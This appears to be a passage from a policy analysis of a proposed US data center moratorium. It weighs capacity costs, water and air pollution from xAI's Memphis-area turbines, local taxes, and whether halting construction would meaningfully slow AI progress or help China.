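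On November 19, two days after the House Democrats' press conference, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut* (Howland, 2026) reported that state ratepayer advocates and the market monitor wanted PJM to postpone its December auction. They warned that holding it on schedule could needlessly cost consumers billions of dollars. Removing data centers from the demand forecast would lower the auction price much as a construction halt would.

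If PJM lowers its forecast and the data centers get built anyway, it will have bought too little capacity to meet demand. Financial analysts at Jefferies, quoted by Utility Dive, attributed the January forecast cut to delayed projects rather than weaker demand. A lower forecast is therefore safe only if PJM can refuse power to data centers that haven't arranged their own supply.

#### Making data centers pay the full cost

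The monitor wants PJM to take data centers out of the general auction and buy their capacity in a separate one. Data centers would pay whatever it costs to attract enough supply for them, and everyone else would pay the price set without them. For a utility that builds its own plants, the equivalent is the 11.5-cent rate in the example. If the complaint is households' capacity costs, this solves it directly and lets construction continue.

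A payment rule would not protect households completely. Data centers would still buy electricity in the same hourly market as everyone else, and when their demand forces PJM to run a more expensive plant, the price rises for all buyers. They would also compete with other buyers for turbines, transformers and construction crews. No payment rule can remove these effects, though requiring data centers to bring new supply would reduce the effect on hourly prices.

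There may also be too little new capacity to buy at any price in the next few years. The monitor has proposed a remedy that resembles a moratorium. In November 2025 it asked FERC to make PJM stop connecting data centers unless there was enough additional generation to serve them, according to Canary Media. Environmental groups, consumer advocates and a bipartisan group of state legislators backed similar ideas, such as requiring data centers to supply their own electricity or lose grid power when demand peaks. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group that includes Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, opposed these proposals.

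The monitor's halt would apply only where power is short and would end for each project once someone supplied its power. It fits the argument about bills much better than the Moratorium Act does, because the Act would also stop data centers in regions with spare capacity.

Supporters of a national halt can fairly reply that full payment is still only a proposal. The Ratepayer Protection Act lets states reject its standard, and Pallone called the White House's pledge from technology companies toothless. Concerns about who would pay also led FERC to approve only part of PJM's emergency purchase plan, Howland (2026) reported in September in *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’ as country’s largest grid operator delays power*. PJM itself had said that the plan's success depended on states protecting their retail customers (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*).

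In June, Pallone said of the slow federal process, "Americans need help now, not in two years." A construction halt would also be slow to help, at least in his state of New Jersey, because PJM has already set capacity prices through May 2029. If it holds the December auction as planned, it will set them through May 2030 before the new Congress takes office. A halt in 2027 might return some money sooner, because PJM holds smaller follow-up auctions in which it can sell back capacity it no longer needs. The main effect on capacity charges would come only in later years, and would depend on whether regulators had already made data centers pay the costs they create.

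## The argument from harm to local communities

Capacity charges are spread over a whole region, but most of the other harms the speakers listed on November 17 fall near the data center. Pingree complained of polluted air and water and damage to health, and McGovern complained of poisoned water. The evidence is strongest for air pollution and weakest for poisoned water. Whether a host community gains financially depends mostly on how it taxes the site.

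### Water use

Evaporating water is a cheap way to remove heat. Removing one kilowatt-hour of heat takes about 1.5 liters, so a typical 120 MW AI site that relied on evaporation all year would lose about 1.1 million gallons a day. That is less water than 4,000 households use at 300 gallons a day each, although the site uses as much electricity as 100,000 households.

A site withdraws more water than it evaporates because evaporation leaves salts behind, and the operator has to drain the salty water before the salts clog the pipes. If the operator drains it when the salts are four times as concentrated as in the incoming water, the same site withdraws 1.5 million gallons a day, evaporates 1.1 million and sends 0.4 million to a sewer or treatment plant. The gap is much wider at power plants. The US Geological Survey found that plants that make power from heat withdrew 133 billion gallons a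 day in 2015 and consumed only about 3 percent of it. A figure for water "use" can therefore differ by a factor of about thirty depending on whether it counts water withdrawn or water consumed.

Some newer AI sites evaporate very little water. They pump liquid past the chips in a sealed loop and cool it with outside air, much as a car's radiator does. This takes more electricity in hot weather. The Moratorium Act treats liquid cooling as a sign of AI hardware, so its power test would cover some of the sites that use the least water.

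Most of the water that US data centers consume is used to generate their electricity. In December 2024, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that the data centers had consumed about 17 billion gallons on site in 2023, and that generating their electricity had consumed another 211 billion, including evaporation from hydropower reservoirs. Food & Water Watch warns in its form letter that AI in the United States "could consume more water than 18.5 million households." The group also expects data centers' energy demand to triple by 2028. If water use also tripled from its 2023 level, it would reach about 680 billion gallons a year, or 100 gallons a day for each of those households, roughly what a small household uses indoors. The claim is plausible if it includes water consumed at power plants, but on-site cooling would then account for less than a tenth of the total.

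Data centers can account for a much larger share of water use in one town than they do nationally. Seventeen billion gallons a year is under 0.02 percent of the water the country withdraws. But in The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, Google's data centers used about 355 million gallons in 2021, more than a quarter of the city's water. Residents learned this only after the city gave up a legal fight to keep the figure from the *Oregonian* newspaper.

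New Mexico has a similar dispute over groundwater. Oracle and OpenAI are building a $165 billion complex there, Project Jupiter, near the Mexican border. Levy (2026), in *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand*, reported for the Associated Press that the Center for Biological Diversity had challenged permits for wells that would supply the complex with millions of gallons of water. The group said the state had ignored its own rules on notifying the public. Farmers and ranchers in the area worry about their water rights. Whether the wells would threaten those rights depends on the aquifer and on who already has a claim to its water.

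#### The charge of poisoned water

The best-documented contamination case is in Morrow County, Oregon, where data centers are only part of the cause. Fertilizer, livestock and food processing had put nitrate, which is dangerous to infants, into the groundwater long before Amazon built data centers there. *Rolling Stone* reported in 2025 that Amazon's cooling systems take in some of this water and evaporate part of it, which concentrates the nitrate. If three-quarters of the water evaporates, a nitrate level of 8 milligrams per liter, which is within the federal limit of 10, rises to 32. The local port then spreads the wastewater on farm fields, where it can seep back into the ground. Oregon has fined the port more than $2 million for spreading too much of it. Amazon responded that its facilities contribute only a small share of the port's wastewater and that the problem predates them.

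In Mansfield, Georgia, a couple living about 1,000 feet from a Meta data center told the *New York Times* in 2025 that their well had filled with sediment after construction began. Meta commissioned a groundwater study, which found that the data center was unlikely to be the cause. Well tests from before construction would have helped settle the question, and counties could require them.

"Poisoning" overstates both cases. In Oregon, data centers may be worsening contamination that others caused, and in Georgia, the complaint is about dirt in a well, the cause of which is disputed.

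### Air pollution from generators and turbines

Most data centers have diesel generators that they run only during power failures and tests. A December 2024 study by Virginia's legislative audit commission found that these generators produced less than 4 percent of the nitrogen oxides in Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centers.

Gas turbines that supply a site's main power run day and night and can pollute far more. Developers buy them because a grid connection can take years. Companies won't build all the gas-fired capacity they plan, but by mid-2026 they had 189 gigawatts in development to power data centers directly, nearly double the figure six months earlier, according to Global Energy Monitor numbers cited in *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026).

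Burning gas at high temperatures turns nitrogen in the air into nitrogen oxides, or NOx. One of these, nitrogen dioxide, harms the lungs of people nearby. NOx also helps form ozone and fine particles, which travel much farther. A selective catalytic reduction (SCR) system removes about 90% of the NOx by mixing ammonia into the exhaust and passing it over a catalyst.

### The xAI turbines in and near Memphis

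Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, has two large data centers in Memphis. At one of them, Colossus 1, it installed more than 30 turbines and applied to the county to keep 15 permanently. The mayor's office asked Chunrong Jia, a University of Memphis professor, to model those 15. Hardiman reported in *Professor says xAI turbines don’t affect air quality* that Jia found no threat to local air quality if xAI's figures were accurate. The city's air tests showed "no dangerous levels" of pollutants, though an expert told the news site MLK50 that the study had ignored wind direction. The county's 2025 permit requires SCR on all 15 turbines and sets a strict NOx limit, so Jia's result may well hold for Colossus 1.

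The worse problem is at Colossus 2. The data center is in the Whitehaven neighborhood of Memphis, but most of its power comes from turbines about a mile away in Southaven, Mississippi. Mississippi let portable turbines run there for up to a year without air permits (Gaffney, *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*). In July, Reuters, citing communications between regulators and the company, reported that xAI had installed 59 turbines without federal clean air permits (*Pollution from Musk’s unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities*, 2026). That was about twice the number xAI had acknowledged (Stanciuc, *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*, 2026). Later that month the state counted 69 turbines with a total capacity of about 1,775 MW, only 14 of which had selective catalytic reduction (SCR).

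#### What the satellites measured

Qiang and colleagues compared hourly satellite scans from April to July 2026 with scans from the same days and hours in the two previous years. For each scan, they took the amount of nitrogen dioxide within 5 kilometers of the turbines and subtracted the amount over similar land 10 to 20 kilometers away, to cancel out citywide changes. The difference grew by an amount equal to 49 percent of the earlier level near the site. Using a second satellite, they found this was the most unusual rise among 656 urban locations in the country.

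The turbines almost certainly caused the increase. It grew as xAI added turbines without SCR, stretched downwind, and was strongest when weak winds let pollution build up. Two nearby power plants would have had to emit about 75 times as much as they did to produce it. But satellites measure the gas in a column of air reaching far above the ground, so a 49 percent rise doesn't mean residents breathed 49 percent more.

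In *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026) used one of the same satellites to estimate how much NOx the turbines emit. Their estimate is four times as high as the one from Qiang and colleagues.

| Source of the figure | NOx per hour | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Permit for the permanent plant | 47 kg | Limits for 41 turbines with SCR |
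| Qiang and colleagues | 216 kg | Each turbine's expected emissions and running time, April to July |
| Gauld and colleagues | 870 kg | Satellite images of the plume, after February |

Gauld and colleagues multiplied the gas in a cross-section of the plume by the wind speed. They raised the result by a factor of 1.78 because the same method had underestimated emissions at seven power plants with monitors in their stacks. Without that correction, their estimate would still have been 489 kilograms. Their study period also ran into August, when emissions peaked, but this can't explain a fourfold gap. Qiang and colleagues checked their lower figure against gas deliveries to the site, which implied between 181 and 309 kilograms in late summer. Continuous monitors in the stacks could settle the disagreement, but Mississippi doesn't require them on the temporary turbines. Both estimates are several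 times the permanent plant's limit.

#### Who breathes it, and how much harm it does

About 116,000 people live in the hotspot as Qiang and colleagues define it. Of these residents, 76 percent are Black and about two-thirds live in Tennessee. The nearest recently active regulatory monitor for nitrogen dioxide is 25 kilometers away.

They estimate that the turbines cause 4.4 early deaths a year, with damage worth $49 million, using their lower emissions figure and a model of how NOx turns into fine particles. Half of those deaths occur more than about 150 kilometers away, and 82 percent are outside Mississippi. The estimate leaves out ozone, asthma from nitrogen dioxide, and particles the turbines emit directly. Using a newer study of how particles affect mortality would raise it to 8.5 deaths. If the emissions estimate from Gauld and colleagues is right and harm rises in proportion to emissions,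 the estimate would rise from 4.4 deaths to about 18.

Measurements show that residents of South Memphis breathe polluted air, but not how much of the pollution comes from xAI. Stephenson (2026), in *Community air monitoring project finds South Memphis is regularly exposed*, reported on a network of low-cost monitors that residents hosted from November to March. Fine particles averaged more than 15 micrograms per cubic meter in the Westwood and Whitehaven area, against an annual federal standard of 9. The county health department objected that the monitors don't meet federal requirements. According to the Memphis Flyer, the closest county monitor was 15 to 20 miles from some of these neighborhoods. The researchers had tested the low-cost monitors beside approved ones for a month, so the readings deserve some weight, though four winter months can't show whether an area meets an annual standard.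 South Memphis also has a refinery, factories and other power plants, and the researchers had not yet used wind data to separate the sources.

Qiang and colleagues calculate that once they include sulfur dioxide and direct particle emissions, xAI's turbines do about as much damage per unit of electricity as the regional grid, which still burns coal. With SCR on every turbine, they would do less damage than the grid. This gives xAI a good reply to someone who wants the data center to use grid power instead, but a weaker reply to a moratorium, since nobody would need to generate that electricity if the data center didn't exist.

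Fitting SCR to every turbine that lacks it would also cut the estimated deaths by 88 percent without a moratorium. But Mississippi has little financial reason to require this. Over 30 years, the benefits of SCR on a new turbine are worth about one and a half times its cost, but the benefits within Mississippi cover less than a third of the cost. The incentive is even weaker because the turbines will be there only briefly. A state that counts only one or two years of benefits will conclude that SCR isn't worth buying, even though the turbine may operate elsewhere for decades.

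#### The lawsuit and the present status

In April 2026 the environmental law groups Earthjustice and the Southern Environmental Law Center sued xAI on behalf of the NAACP, the civil rights organization. According to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, the suit concerns 27 turbines half a mile from homes and a mile from an elementary school. The groups asked the court to shut down the turbines that lack permits, require the best available pollution controls and fine xAI for each day of violation.

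xAI argued that its turbines were "mobile" and so exempt from permits. The Justice Department intervened on the company's side in June and asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that cutting off Colossus 2 would threaten AI innovation and national security. The court refused on October 20. The department also filed a claim seeking a declaration that it can end the suit, according to Moltzen (2026), in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*.

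On October 30, Judge Debra Brown rejected xAI's own motion to dismiss. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) quotes her finding that the turbines "are not 'mobile sources'" under Mississippi's federally approved air quality plan. *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX's Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit* (Ireland, 2026) highlights her holding that the NAACP had the right to sue. Brown has not ruled whether xAI broke the law, but the decision removes its main defense.

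The turbines can keep running in the meantime. Canary Media's *Elon Musk's xAI adds more unpermitted gas generators for data centers* reports that Mississippi approved a permanent plant of 41 turbines with SCR in March, and that the Southern Environmental Law Center appealed. The state environmental department upheld its own permits in November, according to The Daily Memphian's *Mississippi regulator affirms SpaceXAI turbine permits*. Most of the temporary turbines without SCR may stay until some time between March and July 2027. The temporary turbines with SCR, which are the cleanest, may stay only until the end of 2026.

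Opponents expect the permanent plant to do serious harm too. A study that the law center commissioned put the health damage at up to $44 million a year, according to the news site Oil & Gas Watch. That is close to the $49 million estimate for the temporary turbines, which emit about five times the permanent plant's annual NOx limit. But the $44 million figure is a maximum, and the two studies probably count different pollutants, so the similar estimates don't show that the permanent plant will be as harmful as the temporary turbines.

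### Noise and land

Gaffney describes the sound near the Southaven turbines as a constant drone, like a plane that takes off and never leaves. One family told her it kept their children awake. A $7 million sound wall has done little to muffle it, and residents have filed a proposed class action. In July xAI and SpaceX asked the court to throw out several of the claims, arguing that they rest on "flawed legal theories," according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Say Power Plant Noise Suit Claims Are 'Flawed'*.

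Data center noise can disturb people without breaking a local limit. Most noise ordinances set limits in A-weighted decibels, which discount low-pitched sound because human ears are less sensitive to it. A 70-decibel hum at 63 hertz, about two octaves below middle C, counts as only 44 A-weighted decibels, well under a typical nighttime limit of around 55. The hum also passes through walls more easily than higher-pitched sound. Virginia's audit commission found that the constancy of data center noise affected some residents' well-being, though the noise was generally not loud enough to damage hearing. About a third of the state's data centers were near homes.

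Noise from a small source falls by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. Noise from chillers and generators spread across a large campus fades more slowly. A town that wants quiet has to require a wide buffer or limits on low-frequency noise before construction begins.

Nationally, data centers take very little farmland. If all 1,489 planned sites in 350.org's letter covered 800 acres each, like the one in Hill County, Texas, they would occupy about 1.2 million acres, or 0.14 percent of US farmland. That is an overestimate, because many sites are far smaller. But land near transmission lines is scarcer, and losing 800 acres in one township can eliminate several farms.

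### Jobs, taxes and subsidies

In August, President Trump said that if he were a mayor or governor he would want a big data center because "the jobs are enormous" and so are the taxes, according to Levy. He is right about construction jobs, but permanent jobs are far fewer. When Meta announced its data center of more than 2,000 MW in Richland Parish, Louisiana, it expected 5,000 construction workers at the peak and 500 permanent jobs. At that ratio of about one permanent job for every four megawatts, a typical 120 MW site would employ about 30 people once it opened.

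Virginia's audit commission also found that a typical data center building employed about 50 people full-time, about half of them contractors, after as many as 1,500 had worked on it at the height of construction. Most of the industry's economic benefit to the state came from construction. A region can keep construction jobs for years if one project follows another, but a national halt would end them quickly.

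xAI makes the usual case for its own project. Fortune (2025) reported the company's statements that it was paying millions in local taxes, creating hundreds of jobs and spending $80 million on a water recycling plant in Memphis. For Colossus 2, the data center and its tax base are in Tennessee, while the families nearest the turbines are in Mississippi.

#### Loudoun County, Virginia

Loudoun County has gained more from data centers than almost anywhere else. It taxes computer equipment at $4.15 per $100 of assessed value, so a company with $1 billion of servers assessed at half their price owes about $21 million a year. Data centers also require no schools and few roads. The audit commission found that they supplied up to 31 percent of local revenue in Virginia's established markets, and Loudoun's share was the highest. The county cut its tax rate on homes and other real estate from more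 than $1.10 per $100 in the mid-2010s to about 80 cents in 2025.

Servers lose value fast, and Loudoun County's revenue depends on companies replacing them. If the Moratorium Act's ban on "upgrading" covers replacements, the county would lose part of its existing tax base as well as future growth. But the county has its own doubts about that growth. In 2025 it stopped approving data centers automatically where zoning allowed them, and its board now reviews each proposal.

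Loudoun's gain comes partly at the state's expense. Virginia's sales tax exemption for data center equipment cost $928 million in the 2023 fiscal year, and the audit commission found that the state recovered only about half of that in other revenue. Some of the companies would have built in Virginia without the exemption.

#### Caldwell County, North Carolina

Unlike Loudoun, Caldwell County gave up most of the property tax on its data center. Google agreed in 2007 to build in the town of Lenoir, where furniture factories had closed. State and local incentives could reach about $260 million over 30 years for an expected 210 jobs, or about $1.2 million per job. The local governments waived 80 percent of the tax on Google's buildings and all tax on its equipment, the kind of property that Loudoun grew rich by taxing. They therefore gave up at least four dollars for every dollar of property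 tax they collected from Google.

Defenders of the deal can argue that collecting a fifth of the building tax was better than leaving the site empty, which is true if Google would otherwise have gone elsewhere. One county cannot easily escape this kind of competition. But Levy reports that some governors have halted sales tax exemptions for new data centers, and that Governor Greg Abbott of Texas wants to end a tax break worth more than $1 billion a year.

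### Which harms need a national halt

Noise, lost farmland and bad tax deals result from decisions about individual sites, and the host government can usually prevent them by requiring buffers, limiting noise, using zoning and refusing to waive taxes. A national halt would stop projects even in places like Loudoun that have done well from data centers and want to decide for themselves.

Water use needs to be regulated basin by basin. A state can cap withdrawals, require data centers to use treated wastewater or closed-loop cooling, and refuse permits where well levels are falling. Disclosure has to come first, since residents can't weigh a project whose water use is secret. The Moratorium Act's quarterly reports would help, and Congress could require them without stopping construction.

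Air pollution is the best argument for federal action because so much of it crosses state lines. The AI Now Institute argued that moving a project out of Memphis left the same people breathing its pollution, and the satellite evidence supports this. But the obvious federal remedy is an emissions standard that applies to a turbine wherever it operates, rather than a moratorium. In October 2026 the White House began reviewing a proposed rule that could set such a standard for mobile turbines.

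Supporters of a halt can answer that rules did not protect Southaven. xAI ran turbines there for more than a year before a judge rejected its main excuse, and the Justice Department sided with the company. This is a serious objection to relying on regulators, but the Moratorium Act would also have trouble restraining xAI. It sets no penalty, would leave enforcement largely to the same Justice Department, and lets existing equipment keep running. xAI could also argue that a power plant a mile from the data center isn't part of the "connected" site, much as it argued that its turbines were mobile.

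A temporary halt makes more sense where many projects share the same air or water and officials review them one at a time, because it would give officials time to add up the effects before approving more. Mississippi, for example, left the temporary turbines out of its review of the permanent plant, and its draft ozone plan for the county omits them even though it projects emissions through 2036. New York's pause, which is tied to an environmental study, roughly fits that purpose, but the Moratorium Act's halt could last long after any such study ended.

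## The argument that construction should wait until AI is regulated

Congress could decide who pays for a substation, or how much a turbine may pollute, without passing any law about AI models. The Moratorium Act would keep construction stopped until such laws exist, so its sponsors need a further argument about the technology itself. It goes roughly like this:

1. AI threatens jobs, rights and possibly human survival.
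2. The federal government has not regulated it.
3. Progress in AI depends on new data centers.
4. Stopping their construction would therefore give Congress time to regulate.

The argument depends mostly on its third premise, which became harder to defend in 2026. More computing power still speeds up AI research, but companies have lately gained more from better methods than from bigger training runs. Under the moratorium, they could keep improving those methods at their existing sites.

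### How the sponsors make the case

Section 2 of the US Senate text includes ten findings on the dangers of AI, nine of them about business leaders. Six concern jobs. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI expected most white-collar work to be fully automated within 12 to 18 months, and Ford's Jim Farley expected AI to eliminate half of US white-collar jobs within a decade. Another finding concerns Amazon's reported plans to replace at least 600,000 warehouse workers with robots.

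On the risk to people's rights, the findings cite Larry Ellison, the billionaire co-founder of Oracle, who predicted constant AI surveillance that would keep citizens "on their best behavior." They also cite Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, on the risk to human survival. He put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 percent.

The sponsors presumably chose warnings from the AI industry's own leaders because the industry can't easily dismiss them. But the entries on jobs are mostly forecasts, and an executive who sells AI gains from telling investors that it can do most office work. The forecasts also disagree about timing by years. Automating much of a job doesn't always eliminate it, since an accountant whose software does half the work may take on more clients. Hinton's estimate of the chance of human extinction is a personal judgment that nobody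 can check against past cases. The estimate doesn't have to be exact for the argument to hold, though, because a 1 percent chance would also be a good reason to regulate.

The findings then list calls for regulation and "reasonable pauses," which support the bill less well. The open letter of March 2023 asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. A later statement from Hinton, fellow pioneer Yoshua Bengio and others asked for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said they would support slowing down if other countries did too. None of them asked for a halt to construction. Only one finding mentions a data center, Meta's in Louisiana, and it concerns the site's size and electricity use. The findings never state the third premise.

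In a June release from her office, Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez linked data center construction more directly to AI itself, saying Congress had a moral obligation to stop data centers from expanding until it had a framework for "the existential harm AI poses to our society."

On November 17, McGovern used the first two premises when he accused technology companies of displacing jobs and the White House of neglecting AI. Pingree's complaints, as the Times Republican reported them, were about the data centers themselves. Lawrence had gone furthest a week earlier, when he spoke of mass unemployment and of accidentally killing everybody. But he wanted both the moratorium and a pause on advanced AI development, which suggests he doesn't expect a construction halt alone to slow the technology enough.

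The second premise is largely true of federal law. In March the White House asked Congress to prohibit states from regulating AI, according to Truthout's *Sanders and AOC Introduce Bill to Pause New AI Data Centers Nationwide* (2026). California and New York have passed safety laws for developers of the most capable models. Those laws define such models as ones trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology site Jiqizhixin (机器之心). Some very capable models now fall below that threshold.

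### What AI companies use compute for

Developers train a model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as writing code, and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Developers also use a lot of compute on research experiments, testing ideas on smaller models before committing to a large run. The rest of the compute goes to everyday use by customers.

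Companies mostly keep the split among these uses secret. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes making compute allocation public as one of three measures of how fast AI is developing. The quarterly reports that the Moratorium Act requires would cover noise, wastewater and wages, but not what the computers are used for.

A halt would affect jobs most directly through the everyday use of AI. An employer that replaces workers with AI has to buy computing time for as long as it uses the system, and a shortage would raise the price. Some employers would then keep their staff longer. But software is becoming more efficient. If demand for AI work doubled in a year while the computing needed for each task fell by half, existing sites could meet the demand without adding chips.

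Training depends less on new construction than the sponsors assume. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company's recent models had needed little compute. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress, meaning better methods of building and training models, has been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years.

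A single existing site can handle a run of that size. An advanced AI chip performs about 10^15 operations a second at best, and perhaps 40 percent of that during training. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking, a typical 120 MW site might hold 80,000 chips. Together they would complete 10^26 operations in about five weeks.

In a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the AI safety forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's largest models may be exceptions that used more. But existing sites can do more each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, from the research group Epoch AI, which tracks AI trends, estimates that developers need about a sixth as much training compute each year to reach the same capability. At that rate, five weeks of work at the 120 MW site would take six days after one year and one day after two.

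Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This is consistent with the rest of his post, because a company may run many experiments to find a method that lets one training run use little compute. According to the account on Jiqizhixin, developers need a lot of compute for reinforcement learning and for generating artificial training data. The account reports Kaplan's view that a company could stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 operations, even if it did not limit the pace of its research.

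The third premise is therefore partly right. Companies can train better models than today's without new data centers, but more chips could help them find better methods sooner.

### How many months a halt would cost

To estimate the delay, one has to know how much research slows when compute stops growing. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

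speed of software progress = (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Doubling a company's compute speeds up progress by 37 percent if its labor, which includes work that AI systems do, stays the same, while doubling its labor with the same compute speeds up progress by 46 percent. Each input contributes less when the other is scarce, since researchers without chips can't test their ideas.

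The calculation also depends on how fast compute would grow without a halt. The bill would stop 50 gigawatts of planned construction, on the rough estimate made earlier from 350.org's figures, compared with 80 gigawatts already operating. Much of the existing capacity does not serve AI. If a third of it does, the planned sites would nearly triple the power available for AI by about 2028. Newer chips also do more work per watt, so it is reasonable to assume that AI compute would double each year.

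Under Greenblatt's formula, with research labor held constant, a company whose compute stayed flat would fall behind by these amounts:

| Length of the halt | Delay when it ends | Delay one year later |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.6 months | 4 months |
| 2 years | 5 months | 9 to 10 months |
| 3 years | 11 months | 16 months |

The delay keeps growing after the halt ends because the company resumes adding chips from a lower base. It would grow less if developers spent the halt arranging power and storing chips, then installed everything at once. A company could also avoid much of the early delay by moving chips from serving customers to research. If a third of its chips were already doing research, moving another third would replace a full year of growth, though the company would lose a lot of revenue.

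Other models of AI progress give very different answers. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models the length of task, measured in human working time, that AI agents can complete. In this model, spending on compute also drives the discovery of better algorithms, so the growth of this "time horizon" is proportional to the growth of compute. Taken literally, that means a year without added compute would delay progress by about a year. But the model assumes that AI systems could not keep accelerating AI research without more hardware.

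In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a study for the AI governance research institute GovAI, Tadepalli (2026) tested whether AI progress could accelerate indefinitely with compute and human labor both fixed. It did in 49 percent of his simulations. The largest source of uncertainty was how quickly AI systems become more efficient, and he calls for better data on it. If the simulations that showed acceleration are right, a construction halt would delay the process at the start but not stop it.

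Some algorithms help only in large training runs, which would make a freeze on compute a bigger obstacle to AI progress. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an example with invented numbers, in which a design that improves efficiency by 10% in a small run might improve it fourfold in a run 100,000 times larger. He concludes that this makes runaway progress on fixed hardware less likely, but probably not by much.

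METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI helping with the research. Tadepalli attributes less than half of it to AI, because a company has good reason to give more chips to researchers who become more productive, and those chips account for some of the acceleration. He takes this as support for rules that restrict research compute. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily settle the disagreement.

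A delay of two to five months would be short compared with the time Congress needs. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act draft would start 18 months after enactment. On the simple formula, a halt would have to last about four years to delay AI by 18 months. A short delay would matter more if AI is progressing as fast as some observers fear. Cotra (2026) wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation of METR's findings implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. On that forecast, even two months would be valuable, but a halt that Congress passed late in 2027 would come too late.

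Congress would also have to use the time to regulate AI. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026), a critique from the left, calls blocking data centers a "tempting shortcut" and argues that the real work is building democratic oversight of how AI develops. Defenders of the bill can respond that its halt has no end date so that it will last until Congress acts. But AI would keep improving at existing sites while Congress debated.

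### Building abroad and competition with China

On the day the bill appeared, opponents argued that a moratorium would help China. Daly (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders and AOC launch bill to ban new data-center construction* that Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, agreed with Interior Secretary Burgum that a moratorium would wave a "surrender flag" to China. Fetterman wrote that he refused "to help hand the lead in AI to China."

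The longer the halt, the more of its lead the United States would lose. Suppose Chinese developers had a tenth as much compute as American ones and doubled it every year while the American total stayed flat. The American advantage would fall from tenfold to fivefold after one year, and China would catch up in a little over three years. The objection is therefore weak against a one-year pause but much stronger against a bill that could halt construction for many years.

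China could match today's American models well before it matched American compute. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, an institute that studies the risk of human extinction from AI, looked at the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute. It found that the compute needed fell by a factor of roughly 16 to 60 each year. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the compute could reach the current frontier in seven to ten months, with or without a moratorium. A halt in construction would affect how far ahead American companies had moved by then, though they could still use all their existing data centers.

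American companies might also build elsewhere. Without limits on exports, they could send the chips meant for Ohio to Canada or the Persian Gulf, and the halt would mostly change where AI is developed. Anton Leicht, who writes on international AI policy, made this a central objection a week after the bill's introduction. He argues in *Press Play To Continue* that compute, capital and talent would move abroad, and that one country could create a haven by refusing to join a pause. He adds that many governments would want the investment and some would enjoy defying an unpopular America.

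#### What the chip export ban would do

The bill's sponsors anticipated this with the export ban in section 4, which would apply to every country without laws comparable to those the bill requires of Congress. The ban covers networking equipment and data storage for AI, as well as chips and computers. It also covers shipments between foreign countries and transfers within a country.

American companies design most of the world's leading AI chips, so a well-enforced export ban would do a great deal to stop American developers from moving their construction abroad. Most of those chips are made in Taiwan. US export rules already cover some foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, so the government could probably apply the ban to chips that never enter the United States, but it would need Taiwan's help to enforce it.

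The ban and the halt would also reinforce each other. If American data centers couldn't install more chips and foreign ones couldn't buy them, chipmakers would lose most of their market for AI hardware and cut production. Compute would then grow slowly for some time after the halt ended, so the delays could be longer than those in the table.

But the ban would leave several routes open:

- China could keep building data centers with chips it designs and makes itself. It would lose whatever American chips it still buys, so it would grow more slowly than it does now, while American capacity hardly grew at all.
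- Chips already installed abroad could keep running. Leicht points out that their owners could concentrate them in one place, though some such transfers would violate the ban.
- Section 4 covers hardware, so American researchers could take jobs overseas, and companies could run their models on foreign machines that are already in place.
- Smugglers would have more customers, because the ban would apply to nearly every country at once.

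Efficient training makes these gaps more serious. Some proposals for an international agreement on AI depend on monitoring every cluster of chips large enough to train a dangerous model. backslashN worries that if frontier models need fewer than 10^26 operations, clusters too small to monitor may soon be enough.

Much of the harm from the export ban would fall on American allies. Britain, Japan and South Korea would probably lose access to new American AI hardware on the day the bill became law. The ban has no exception for universities, hospitals or allied armed forces. It covers sales to "any person" in an affected country, including American companies that need replacement parts for their own data centers there. The US also relies on some of these allies for the machines that make AI chips and the memory that goes into them, and they could retaliate. In the longer term, the ban would give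 Chinese manufacturers new customers.

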